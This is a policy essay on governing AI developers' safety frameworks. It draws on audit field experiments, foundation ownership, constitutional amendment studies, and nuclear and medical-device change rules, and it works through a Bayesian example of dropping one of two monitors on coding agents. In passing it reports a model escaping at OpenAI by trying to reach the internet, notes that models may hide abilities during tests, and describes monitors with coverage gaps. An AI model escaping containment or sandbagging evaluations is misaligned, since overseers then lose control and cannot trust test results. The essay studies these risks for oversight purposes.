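| What the auditors examine | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities; whether safeguards block harmful requests | Quickly | High |
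| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, how warnings reach the board | Most slowly | Low |

The September escape at OpenAI shows why one kind of audit can't replace another. A test of the model might have shown that it would try to get onto the internet. A test of the systems might have found the gap in the network and the automatic shutdown that didn't work. Neither would necessarily have revealed that staff didn't know whether to stop the run. An auditor could have learned this by asking the people on duty that weekend.

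The paper probably overestimates how long findings about an AI developer's governance stay valid. It assumes that governance structures seldom change, but both Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their safety frameworks in 2026. An audit of who can approve which decisions might be out of date in a few months, though it would be cheap to repeat.

Governance has had the least outside attention. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers bought tests of particular abilities and security certificates, but found little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The 2026 inspections moved from models to the systems around them. Amodei's description of an embedded evaluator's job goes further and includes verifying that a company keeps its commitments.

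An evaluator with that job could begin with the last few changes to a company's safety framework. The minutes should show whether the board voted, whether anyone consulted the trust, and what evidence the directors had. This would take days and would reveal none of the technical secrets that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. No published inspection of OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have done this.

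## Experiments and statistics from outside AI

None of the inspections at OpenAI or Anthropic had a comparison group. METR might have reported something different if a regulator had chosen and paid it, but nobody has tried that at an AI developer. Researchers in other fields have compared hundreds of audits, companies and constitutions under different rules, and in one study they assigned the rules at random.

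### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

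Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
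- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Because the plants under the new rules were chosen at random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the rules.

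The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old rules. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is relevant to the argument about METR's ties to AI companies, because it suggests that how an evaluator is chosen, paid and checked can affect its reports, however honest its staff are.

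Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the decline was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants accounted for part of the overall decline. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the decline shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

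The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cut the most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants therefore responded to honest audits mainly when an honest audit could lead to a severe penalty.

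### Why the parts of the trial are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with repeat checks.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. At the plants under the new rules, reported pollution jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers couldn't compare auditors who had the bonus with similar ones who didn't. An AI developer that paid its evaluators through a central fund and changed nothing else therefore couldn't expect an 80% drop in false reports.

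The trial's results would apply best to tests that a second team can repeat. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney and compare their readings with a fixed legal limit. At an AI developer, two teams could measure how much agent activity a monitor covers, or check whether an automatic shutdown works. They would find it harder to check each other's judgment of how much AI is speeding up research, since METR found that evidence on this question had several plausible interpretations.

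Random checks also deter less when each team does few audits. One audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. With a 20% chance of a check at each plant, a team that falsified all 15 audits would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one check. A team that assessed three AI models a year would have only a 49% chance. Repeating every assessment would be better. Rich developers could easily afford this, though they might struggle to find a second qualified team.

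Random assignment has a similar problem, because it needs a pool of competent auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may suit complex work, such as financial audits, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so a regulator could assign a team for two or three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

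The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The state's regulator could also close plants. If an honest audit of an AI developer led at most to a $1 million fine, as under California's SB 53, audit reports might improve much more than the developer's behavior.

### Companies that foundations control

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are unusual among American technology companies, but foundations control many businesses in Northern Europe. An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit that controls a company. It has no owners or members, and *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) notes that people sometimes call them "self-owning institutions". Bosch, Rolex and the Indian group Tata have foundation owners. Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to compare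 them statistically with others.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for other companies.

That comparison is biased in favour of the foundations. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation once it is well established, perhaps 30 years after starting it. A company that failed in its fifth year did so before it could become foundation-owned, so its failure is counted among the ordinary companies. The researchers acknowledge this and make a second comparison, limited to companies that reached the age of 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

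This is a fairer comparison, but some bias probably remains, since a company that was 45 years old when a foundation acquired it had already survived the previous 15 years. "Gone" also includes companies that merged or were sold, so a foundation that refuses every offer will do well on this measure even if its business is no healthier.

The researchers found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in how often they closed or merged. A family that intends to keep its company may therefore provide about as much stability as a foundation.

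The larger problem is that founders choose whether to set up a foundation. Those who do may already care more about the long term, or have profitable companies that need little outside money. Thomsen and colleagues say this kind of selection is very likely, and they don't recommend forcing companies to adopt foundation ownership. They also didn't test whether long-term ownership improves financial performance. They cite earlier research to argue that foundation-owned companies can compete successfully, but this doesn't show that a foundation would improve any particular company.

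Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) made the less cautious claim that Danish industrial foundations last five times longer than other companies. The researchers later disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project. This funding is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

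### Would a foundation replace the people in charge?

The most useful finding for AI governance may be about how often managers leave. Managers left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, after adjusting for the number of managers and company size. But a year of losses raised departures more at foundation-owned companies than at family firms. The researchers suggest that foundations can replace managers more easily than families can replace themselves or their relatives.

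The Danish data suggest that foundations are willing to change managers when a company loses money. The data don't show whether a foundation would dismiss a chief executive whose company was making a lot of money while taking unacceptable risks, which an AI developer's foundation or trust might have to do.

The purposes also differ. Danish industrial foundations mostly aim to preserve a company, so survival is a reasonable measure of their success. The missions of OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust could require them to put their company at risk, for example by holding back a model while competitors released theirs. Survival is a weaker measure of their success, because an AI developer could last for 40 years and still do great harm.

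Foundation-owned companies also tend to pay for their own growth. Shareholders' funds made up 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies, so they depended less on lenders. Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing power may put its trustees under financial pressures that Danish foundations mostly avoid.

Danish industrial foundations also have a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority. State attorneys general have a similar role for OpenAI's foundation, but the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust gave no public official such a role. The Danish results therefore come from foundations that already face an outside check.

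### How long constitutions last

Constitutions provide a longer record of how people treat rules that are meant to be hard to change. Only half last more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, their 2007 working paper from the same project, identifies ambitious executives as a main threat and finds that wars and other crises make a constitution more likely to fail.

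Another draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that constitutions tend to last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, and when they are specific and flexible enough to amend. Flexibility probably helps because people eventually replace a constitution they can't amend, so entrenching a rule may not protect it.

Norway's 1814 constitution is a good example of this flexibility. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes a paper in which Ginsburg and Melton praised it as a better model than the older American one. By then, Norway had made 316 amendments in 67 different years, or about one year in three. The United States is an exception to their theory, because its constitution has lasted since 1789 even though a small group wrote it, it isn't very detailed, and it is extremely hard to change. According to The Local, Norway's foreign ministry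 provided all the funding for the program that published the paper.

These are statistical associations, and other causes could explain them. A peaceful country might find it easy both to agree on amendments and to keep its constitution. A constitution can also last without restraining anyone. A government could keep the text and ignore it, or amend it until little of the original protection remained.

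AI safety frameworks last much less time than constitutions. Anthropic completely rewrote its own within two and a half years. If the evidence on constitutions applies to these frameworks, making one very hard to amend might lead the company to abandon it. A charter provision could be different, because directors and stockholders must follow Delaware law to replace it.

### Does a harder amendment rule prevent amendments?

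In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton questioned whether countries amend their constitutions less often when amendments require more votes. They found that a country's "amendment culture" predicted constitutional change better than its formal amendment rule did. They defined this culture as shared attitudes about whether amendments are desirable, but measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

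This measure can give odd results. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the measure rates American culture as very resistant to amendment because Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation, their first constitution. What Americans did in the 1780s is weak evidence of what they think about amendments now.

Tsebelis (2021) argues more broadly in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that including a country's past amendment rate in the statistics can hide the effect of the rules, because that rate partly reflects the same politics and institutions as the present one. The 790 constitutions Ginsburg and Melton examined also included those of undemocratic countries, where rulers may ignore the amendment rule.

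Tsebelis studied 94 democracies and scored how hard each one's constitution is to amend. The score is roughly the sum of the vote shares an amendment needs at each stage. For example, Greece requires three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, with an election in between, so its score is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$. Tsebelis then adjusted the scores for details such as the difference between two legislative chambers.

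Countries whose rules made amendment harder amended less often. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty was associated with a decrease of about a third of a standard deviation in the frequency of amendments. A correlation of this size explains only about 11% of the variation in frequency among countries.

Tsebelis also found that amendment rates varied more among countries with easy rules. Hard rules keep amendments rare, but people may not want amendments even where the rules are easy. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* notes that India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often as Spain, though the two constitutions are about equally easy to amend. The paper finds that both formal rules and social capital, meaning civic participation and trust, help explain amendment rates in democracies.

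*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* studies 54 countries using another measure of culture. Individualistic countries, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amended their constitutions more often. So culture probably matters, but the later studies don't support the conclusion that formal rules have no effect.

For an AI developer, this suggests that a strict amendment rule can help if somebody enforces it, as a court can enforce a company's charter. A rule in a voluntary safety framework is closer to one that a ruler can ignore. It might still influence a company whose staff and directors take it seriously, but this would depend on their habits.

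### Emergency powers and their abuse

About 90% of constitutions have rules for emergencies. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Economists can therefore check whether the dangers that Ackerman and other theorists describe occur in practice.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied the aftermath of natural disasters, which make for a cleaner comparison than riots because a government can provoke a riot in order to declare an emergency. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

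The economists had not expected this. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. *Emergencies* reports that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, so a strong executive isn't necessarily a disadvantage in a disaster.

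But countries choose their emergency rules, often because of their history. A country with poor public services and frequent unrest might give its executive broad powers and also lose more people in a flood. The figures are a reason to distrust broad emergency powers, but they don't prove that the powers caused the deaths.

Governments also break their emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules than democracies, and declarations over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters.

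In a smaller set of 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds and where the legislature had two chambers. Governments may sometimes bypass the legislature because a second chamber makes approval harder to get, though the association alone can't establish this.

Emergency rules still seem to have some effect. In an earlier article on why governments declare emergencies, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found signs that constitutional limits affected even governments that had come to power in a military coup.

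For AI developers, these studies are most relevant to permission to skip a safety test and to government orders like the one that took two of Anthropic's models offline. They support keeping the permitted grounds for both few and specific. They are less relevant to the power to halt a training run, because the person who uses it has much less to gain. A long halt might end a project that an executive disliked, but it wouldn't let anyone run a dangerous model.

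### How far the findings carry over

Even a reliable average may be a poor guide to a few companies, since any one of them could be as unusual as the U.S. Constitution is among constitutions. The leading AI developers are also much richer than the plants in Gujarat, and their technology can change between yearly audits.

| Finding | Strength of the design | What must hold for it to apply to AI developers |
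|---|---|---|
| Auditors filed about 80% fewer false reports under new rules on assignment, pay and checks | Strong, because of random assignment and repeat measurements; but one state, two years and a package of changes | Two teams can repeat the same test, qualified evaluators are available, tests keep up with new models, and someone penalizes bad results |
| Foundation-owned companies tend to last longer than others | Weak on cause, because founders chose this form of ownership | The foundation can resist large investors and will act against a profitable but dangerous project |
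| Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer | Moderate; a long record, but stable countries may differ in other ways | Companies abandon rules that they can't update, and the rules that last still restrain them |
| In democracies, harder amendment rules go with fewer amendments | Moderate; the method answers earlier criticisms, but the effect is modest | Somebody enforces the rule, and it doesn't block safeguards against new dangers |
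| Broad emergency powers go with more deaths after disasters, and easily declared emergencies with greater harm to rights | Moderate to weak on cause; disasters are outside a government's control, but its emergency rules aren't | Executives have similar reasons to misuse emergencies, including ones that last only hours |

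## What evidence an amendment should have to show

AI developers' published amendment rules mostly specify who approves a change to a safety framework. They include little about what evidence the approvers should review first, so a board can follow the procedure exactly and still approve a bad change without enough evidence. Regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices have dealt with this problem for longer, because owners and manufacturers keep changing the plants and devices after the government has approved them.

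### How American nuclear plants sort their changes

Every American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this analysis when it licenses the plant. Over the following decades, the owner replaces parts and rewrites procedures too often for the NRC to review each change. A rule dating from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner make some changes without NRC approval and requires a license amendment for the rest.

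The present text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An owner needs the NRC's prior approval to change the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits in the license. The owner also needs approval for any other change that would do one of these eight things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the safety analysis would happen
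- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety would malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a type of accident that the analysis doesn't cover
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis doesn't cover
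- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

An owner who makes a change without the NRC's prior approval must keep a written evaluation explaining why none of these criteria applies, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The criteria determine whether the NRC must review a change, not whether the change is safe. The NRC introduced the present wording in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) and dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it had led people to confuse the two.

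The 1999 revision also raised the threshold for approval. Owners had previously needed it if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which could cover any increase. The new wording set the threshold at more than a minimal increase. For a radiation dose, a minimal increase is at most 10% of the gap between the dose the owner now calculates for an accident and the legal limit, with a lower ceiling for some accidents. In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the dose to control room operators from 4 rem to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5. The owner would need approval because the change would use up half the remaining margin, even though the dose would stay within the limit.

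Small changes can still add up, because the owner measures each one from the latest calculated dose. Seven successive changes that each took the full 10% would use up just over half of the original margin.

The NRC treats backup systems more strictly. A change always counts as more than minimal if it undoes a specific commitment to have spare equipment, or to keep two systems separate or different in design. The equivalent at an AI developer would be removing one of two independent safeguards because the other had always worked.

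### What happened at San Onofre

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) estimates that owners screen about 475 changes per reactor each year under this rule and fully evaluate about five of them against the eight criteria.

The report examines the rule's best-known failure, at the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in its two reactors in 2010 and 2011, after deciding that the new design didn't need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. The leak was harmless, with an estimated dose to the public of 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But inspectors found unexpected wear in both reactors, and the company closed them permanently in 2013.

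NRC inspectors looked at the company's evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine inspection, and accepted it. Specialists who reread it after the shutdown found conclusions without enough support, and changes of method that the company should have considered but hadn't listed. A former regional official told the inspector general that the NRC would not have approved the design.

Three senior NRC managers, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), saw the case differently. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, they called the problems with the 50.59 process "tangential" to the technical cause, a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. They pointed out that the plant still had to follow every other safety rule, including a design-checking rule that Edison had broken.

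The regional official was speaking with hindsight, and the managers were assessing their own agency. A reviewer in 2009 would not have known which part would fail, so the case doesn't establish that prior approval would have caught the error. The case is stronger evidence that the NRC wasn't reliably checking how owners used their freedom. NRC staff were supposed to review owners' updated safety reports within 90 days, but the inspector general found that they met this deadline for only 5 of 21 recent updates and took more than a year to review 9 others. Two of the staff responsible called these reviews a low priority.

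In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving owners more freedom. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal. They could also adopt new methods of analysis without approval for each one, if the NRC had approved their program for checking such methods. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages owners from using better methods, because even an improvement can require a license amendment.

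The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the proposed limits. A single change could add less than one in two million to the yearly risk of damage to a reactor's core, and the total risk would have to stay below one in 10,000. The limit on the total would keep small changes from adding up indefinitely. The committee, which advises the NRC, supports the proposal overall. But it notes that owners would have little guidance on judging whether they had kept enough safety margin, and recommends auditing the first "licensee self-approvals" to check whether they had. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman wanted the commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

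### Medical devices whose changes the regulator approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, handles changes to devices that use AI differently. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

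According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. For example, a company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could promise to release the new version only if that version found at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans.

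Such plans are attractive for AI governance because the company chooses the test before it knows the result, and before a rival's launch gives it a reason to prefer an easy one. But little evidence seems to have been published yet on how well the plans work. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, and the current version, from August 2025, describes what a plan should contain but doesn't report how devices have performed under one.

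### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear rule depends on an agreed analysis of what could go wrong, so that an owner can compare the plant before and after a change. AI developers mostly lack one, and without a stated starting level, the test of "more than a minimal increase" is hard to apply. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

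An AI model may hide an ability during a test, whereas a pump works no better when an inspector is watching. Stelling and colleagues also point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible. Medical devices are also a poor comparison because software that reads brain scans has one job that a company can measure, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

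Both systems also have a regulator that can reject a change. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a developer that adopted the nuclear criteria would need to name another body, such as a trust or an outside safety board, to approve the larger changes.

The criterion on methods of evaluation may be the most useful one to copy. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have needed outside approval in July 2026 to redefine its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI would have needed it to stop judging its safeguards by rerunning capability tests, even though it had good reason to think that method was flawed. AI developers would probably complain, as plant owners do, that the rule delays better methods. One remedy would be to let them use an improved test at once if they keep running the old one until someone outside the company has compared the results.

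### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases, for example, a claim has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

OpenAI already places the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk for some decisions, such as whether to continue a run after a serious alert. The same principle suits amendments that loosen a safeguard, because the people proposing the change usually control the tests and the staff who run them. Critics would therefore find it much harder to prove that the change was dangerous.

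The standard should depend on what is at stake. Suppose that a change brings a benefit $B$ if it is safe and does harm $H$ if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that the change is safe, then making it is worthwhile on average when

$$pB>(1-p)H,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If the possible harm $H$ equals the benefit $B$, the change only needs to be more likely safe than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the probability $p$ that the change is safe has to exceed 90%, and if the harm is 99 times the benefit, $p$ has to exceed 99%. Developers can rarely measure $H$ and $B$ well, but they could set a few standards in advance for different levels of harm. $B$ should count benefits to everyone, because a company that counted only its own profits could justify almost any change that would mostly harm other people.

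Tightening a rule usually needs less evidence than loosening one, because a needless safeguard mostly wastes money and time, and the company can remove it later. But a filter that blocks legitimate questions about viruses could delay a vaccine, and an extra monitor with access to every system would give attackers another way in. It would be enough for someone to explain why a new safeguard is more likely to help than to hurt.

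Many of the framework revisions since 2023 loosened some rules and tightened others. If directors must accept or reject such a package whole, they may approve a bad change to get the improvements they want. Packages can also be very large. The NRC's 2026 proposal combines 17 measures in 553 pages, and its advisory committee warned that the breadth and speed of the work could produce contradictions. A developer could reduce the risk of approving a bad change by having directors vote on each loosened safeguard separately.

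### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the remaining safeguards work in the cases that testers tried | The model may recognize a test, or all the testers may overlook the same weakness |
| Incidents and near misses | How safeguards fail in real use | Staff have to notice them, and a quiet period says little about rare dangers |
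| Safety case | How the evidence supports the conclusion, and what it assumes | One false assumption can undermine the whole argument |
| Outside review | Whether someone outside the company accepts the argument | The company may choose the reviewer and what the reviewer sees |
| Written dissent | Objections that a summary left out | Staff may be afraid to write one |

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make in an AI safety case: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Dropping a safeguard weakens the second argument. The developer then has to show that the remaining safeguards are enough, or rely more heavily on one of the other two arguments.

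Written dissent is the least burdensome of the five. While the NRC was preparing its 2015 review of San Onofre, an employee formally refused to agree to changes in one chapter. The NRC recorded in an appendix how it resolved the objection, and the employee eventually signed. An AI developer could let anyone who ran the relevant tests attach a signed or anonymous objection to a proposal. Directors could still approve the change, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, so its staff might want a written promise of protection before objecting.

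### A proposal to drop one of two monitors

Suppose a developer uses two monitors to check the actions of its internal coding agents. The second is expensive, and managers propose to drop it. The change is safe if the first monitor alone would miss only 1% of harmful actions, and unsafe if it would miss 10%. All the figures here are invented, and a real monitor could have any miss rate, but this example considers only two to keep the arithmetic short.

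The directors start out 70% confident that the change is safe, and the company's rule requires 99%. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if safe})}{P(\text{evidence if unsafe})}.$$

A confidence of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To raise confidence from 70% to 99%, the evidence must be about 42 times ($99/2.33$) more likely if the change is safe than if it is not.

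To get this evidence, testers could plant harmful actions among the agents' work and count how many the first monitor catches. The monitor catches each one 99% of the time if the change is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't, so each catch is 1.1 times as likely if the change is safe. Forty catches in a row are about 45 times as likely ($1.1^{40}$) if the change is safe, which is just enough.

The monitor is ten times more likely to miss a planted action if the change is unsafe, so one miss cancels the effect of about 24 catches. A monitor that missed one action would have to catch 64 of 65 to meet the standard. Testers should decide how many actions to plant before they start, and they should report every result. Otherwise they could run several sets of 40 and show the directors only a set with no misses.

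The calculation assumes that the tests are sound. If the monitor had a gap in coverage like OpenAI's, and testers planted harmful actions only in the part it covered, it could catch all of them and still miss everything in the gap. Forty tests that shared this flaw would provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose there is some chance of a flaw that would let any monitor, however bad, pass every test. This table shows how strong the evidence from 40 catches out of 40 would then be.

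| Chance that the tests share such a flaw | How many times likelier the result is if the change is safe | Directors' confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 27 | 98.5% |
| 5% | 11 | 96.2% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 89.0% |

With a 1% chance of a flaw, the testers could still reach 99% by planting 53 actions instead of 40. With a 5% chance, no number of further catches would be enough, because an unsafe change would still get a perfect score at least 5% of the time. A perfect score would therefore always be less than 20 times as likely from a safe change as from an unsafe one.

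The developer could get more helpful evidence from a different kind of test, in which an outside team invents its own attacks and carries them out anywhere in the system. Suppose the monitor would withstand this team 80% of the time if the change is safe and 20% if it isn't. Success would then be four times as likely if the change is safe. Combined with the 40 planted actions and a 5% chance of a flaw in those tests, this gives a ratio of about 43, just over what the rule requires. But if the outside team used the company's list of test cases, it might repeat the flaw and add almost no evidence.

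The required ratio also depends on how confident the directors are at the start. If they were 90% confident, the evidence would need to be only 11 times more likely, and if they were 50% confident, 99 times. Managers who wanted the change could therefore make it easier to pass by persuading the directors to start out more confident. The company could prevent this by writing the required ratio into its amendment rule, or by having people outside the project set the starting figure before testing begins.

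### Notice, review and expiry

The state laws and the European code let developers report a change after making it. Notice before the change would let critics look for flaws in the evidence while the safeguard is still in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives public notice when a plant applies to amend its license, and members of the public can request a hearing.

Public notice tends to help organizations that have the resources to respond. When the NRC proposed changing 50.59 itself in 1998, it allowed 60 days for comments, but 54 of the 60 commenters were plant owners, their suppliers, industry groups or law firms. A developer could reach a wider range of critics by sending its evidence directly to several evaluators. If the evidence described a weakness that attackers could use, the developer could leave that description out of the public notice.

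Companies also need to be careful about what expires. When permission to skip a safeguard expires, the safeguard returns, but a safeguard with its own expiry date can disappear without anyone having to justify removing it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC and several other agencies to make certain regulations lapse within five years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). The NRC then proposed conditional expiry dates for several rules that the magazine describes as obsolete, and for its rule on aircraft impacts. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the main sunset rule as completed on 8 January 2026, with part of it withdrawn. Expiry is a reasonable way to clear out obsolete rules, but for a working safeguard it moves the burden of proof to the people who want to keep it.

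For AI, the arrival of a more capable model is probably a better time for review than a fixed date. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions by today's agents may miss far more of those by the next generation, so evidence for dropping a second monitor would go out of date when the agents changed.

The table below puts these choices together. Nobody has published this combination as a proposal, and its percentages and periods are judgments, not findings.

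| Change | Required confidence | Evidence | Notice | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening | More likely than not to help | A written explanation | None needed beforehand | Review within a year |
| Loosening, where any harm would be limited and reversible | 90% | Tests with a pass mark set beforehand | 14 days | Review at the next major model |
| Loosening, where harm could be severe or irreversible | 99% | At least two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, a safety case, outside review and any written dissent | 30 days | Lapses at the next major model unless confirmed |
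| Urgent loosening | More likely than not to reduce total harm | Whatever is available, in writing | Same day, to a body outside management | Lapses after 14 days unless confirmed |

### Urgent changes that lapse unless confirmed

A developer under attack may need to set a safeguard aside before anyone can gather this evidence. To shut out an intruder, for example, it might have to let a model change the company's network without the usual human approval. The formula for the standard of proof supports a lower standard here, because keeping the safeguard could also do serious harm.

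A temporary amendment would allow this without permanently weakening the rule. It would need the agreement of both an executive and someone executives can't dismiss, and it would lapse after 14 days unless directors confirmed it at the ordinary standard. A second temporary amendment would need new evidence, because otherwise the company could renew the first one indefinitely. This is simpler than Ackerman's rising majorities and suits a company, where directors who share the same interests might reach an 80% majority as easily as 51%.

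Two weeks without an incident would be weak grounds for confirming a change. If an unsafe change caused one noticeable incident a month on average, and a safe one caused none, then 14 days without an incident would be only about 1.6 times as likely with a safe change as with an unsafe one. The company would need to use the time to run tests.

Some changes are unsuitable for this procedure because restoring the safeguard wouldn't undo the harm. If a company relaxed the protection of a model's weights for two weeks and someone copied them, the change would expire too late to prevent it. The procedure also shouldn't be used to change the amendment rule itself or the power to order a halt.

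Many changes that seem urgent can also wait if the company prepares for them early. In 1999, the NRC let owners install new equipment before the NRC had approved its use, as long as the installation and testing didn't need approval. The owner took the risk that the NRC would refuse. An AI developer could likewise build and test a cheaper monitor while still running the old one, then switch as soon as the evidence was good enough.

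### Would people ignore a strict rule?

Employees may describe a large change as a small one to avoid a demanding procedure. Between 1989 and 2014, 53 nuclear plants replaced their steam generators under 50.59, a rule that allows some changes without a license amendment. Only six went through the stricter procedure of getting an amendment before making this major change. Many of the 53 replacements may have been close copies of the old equipment, so the figures don't prove that owners evaded the rule.

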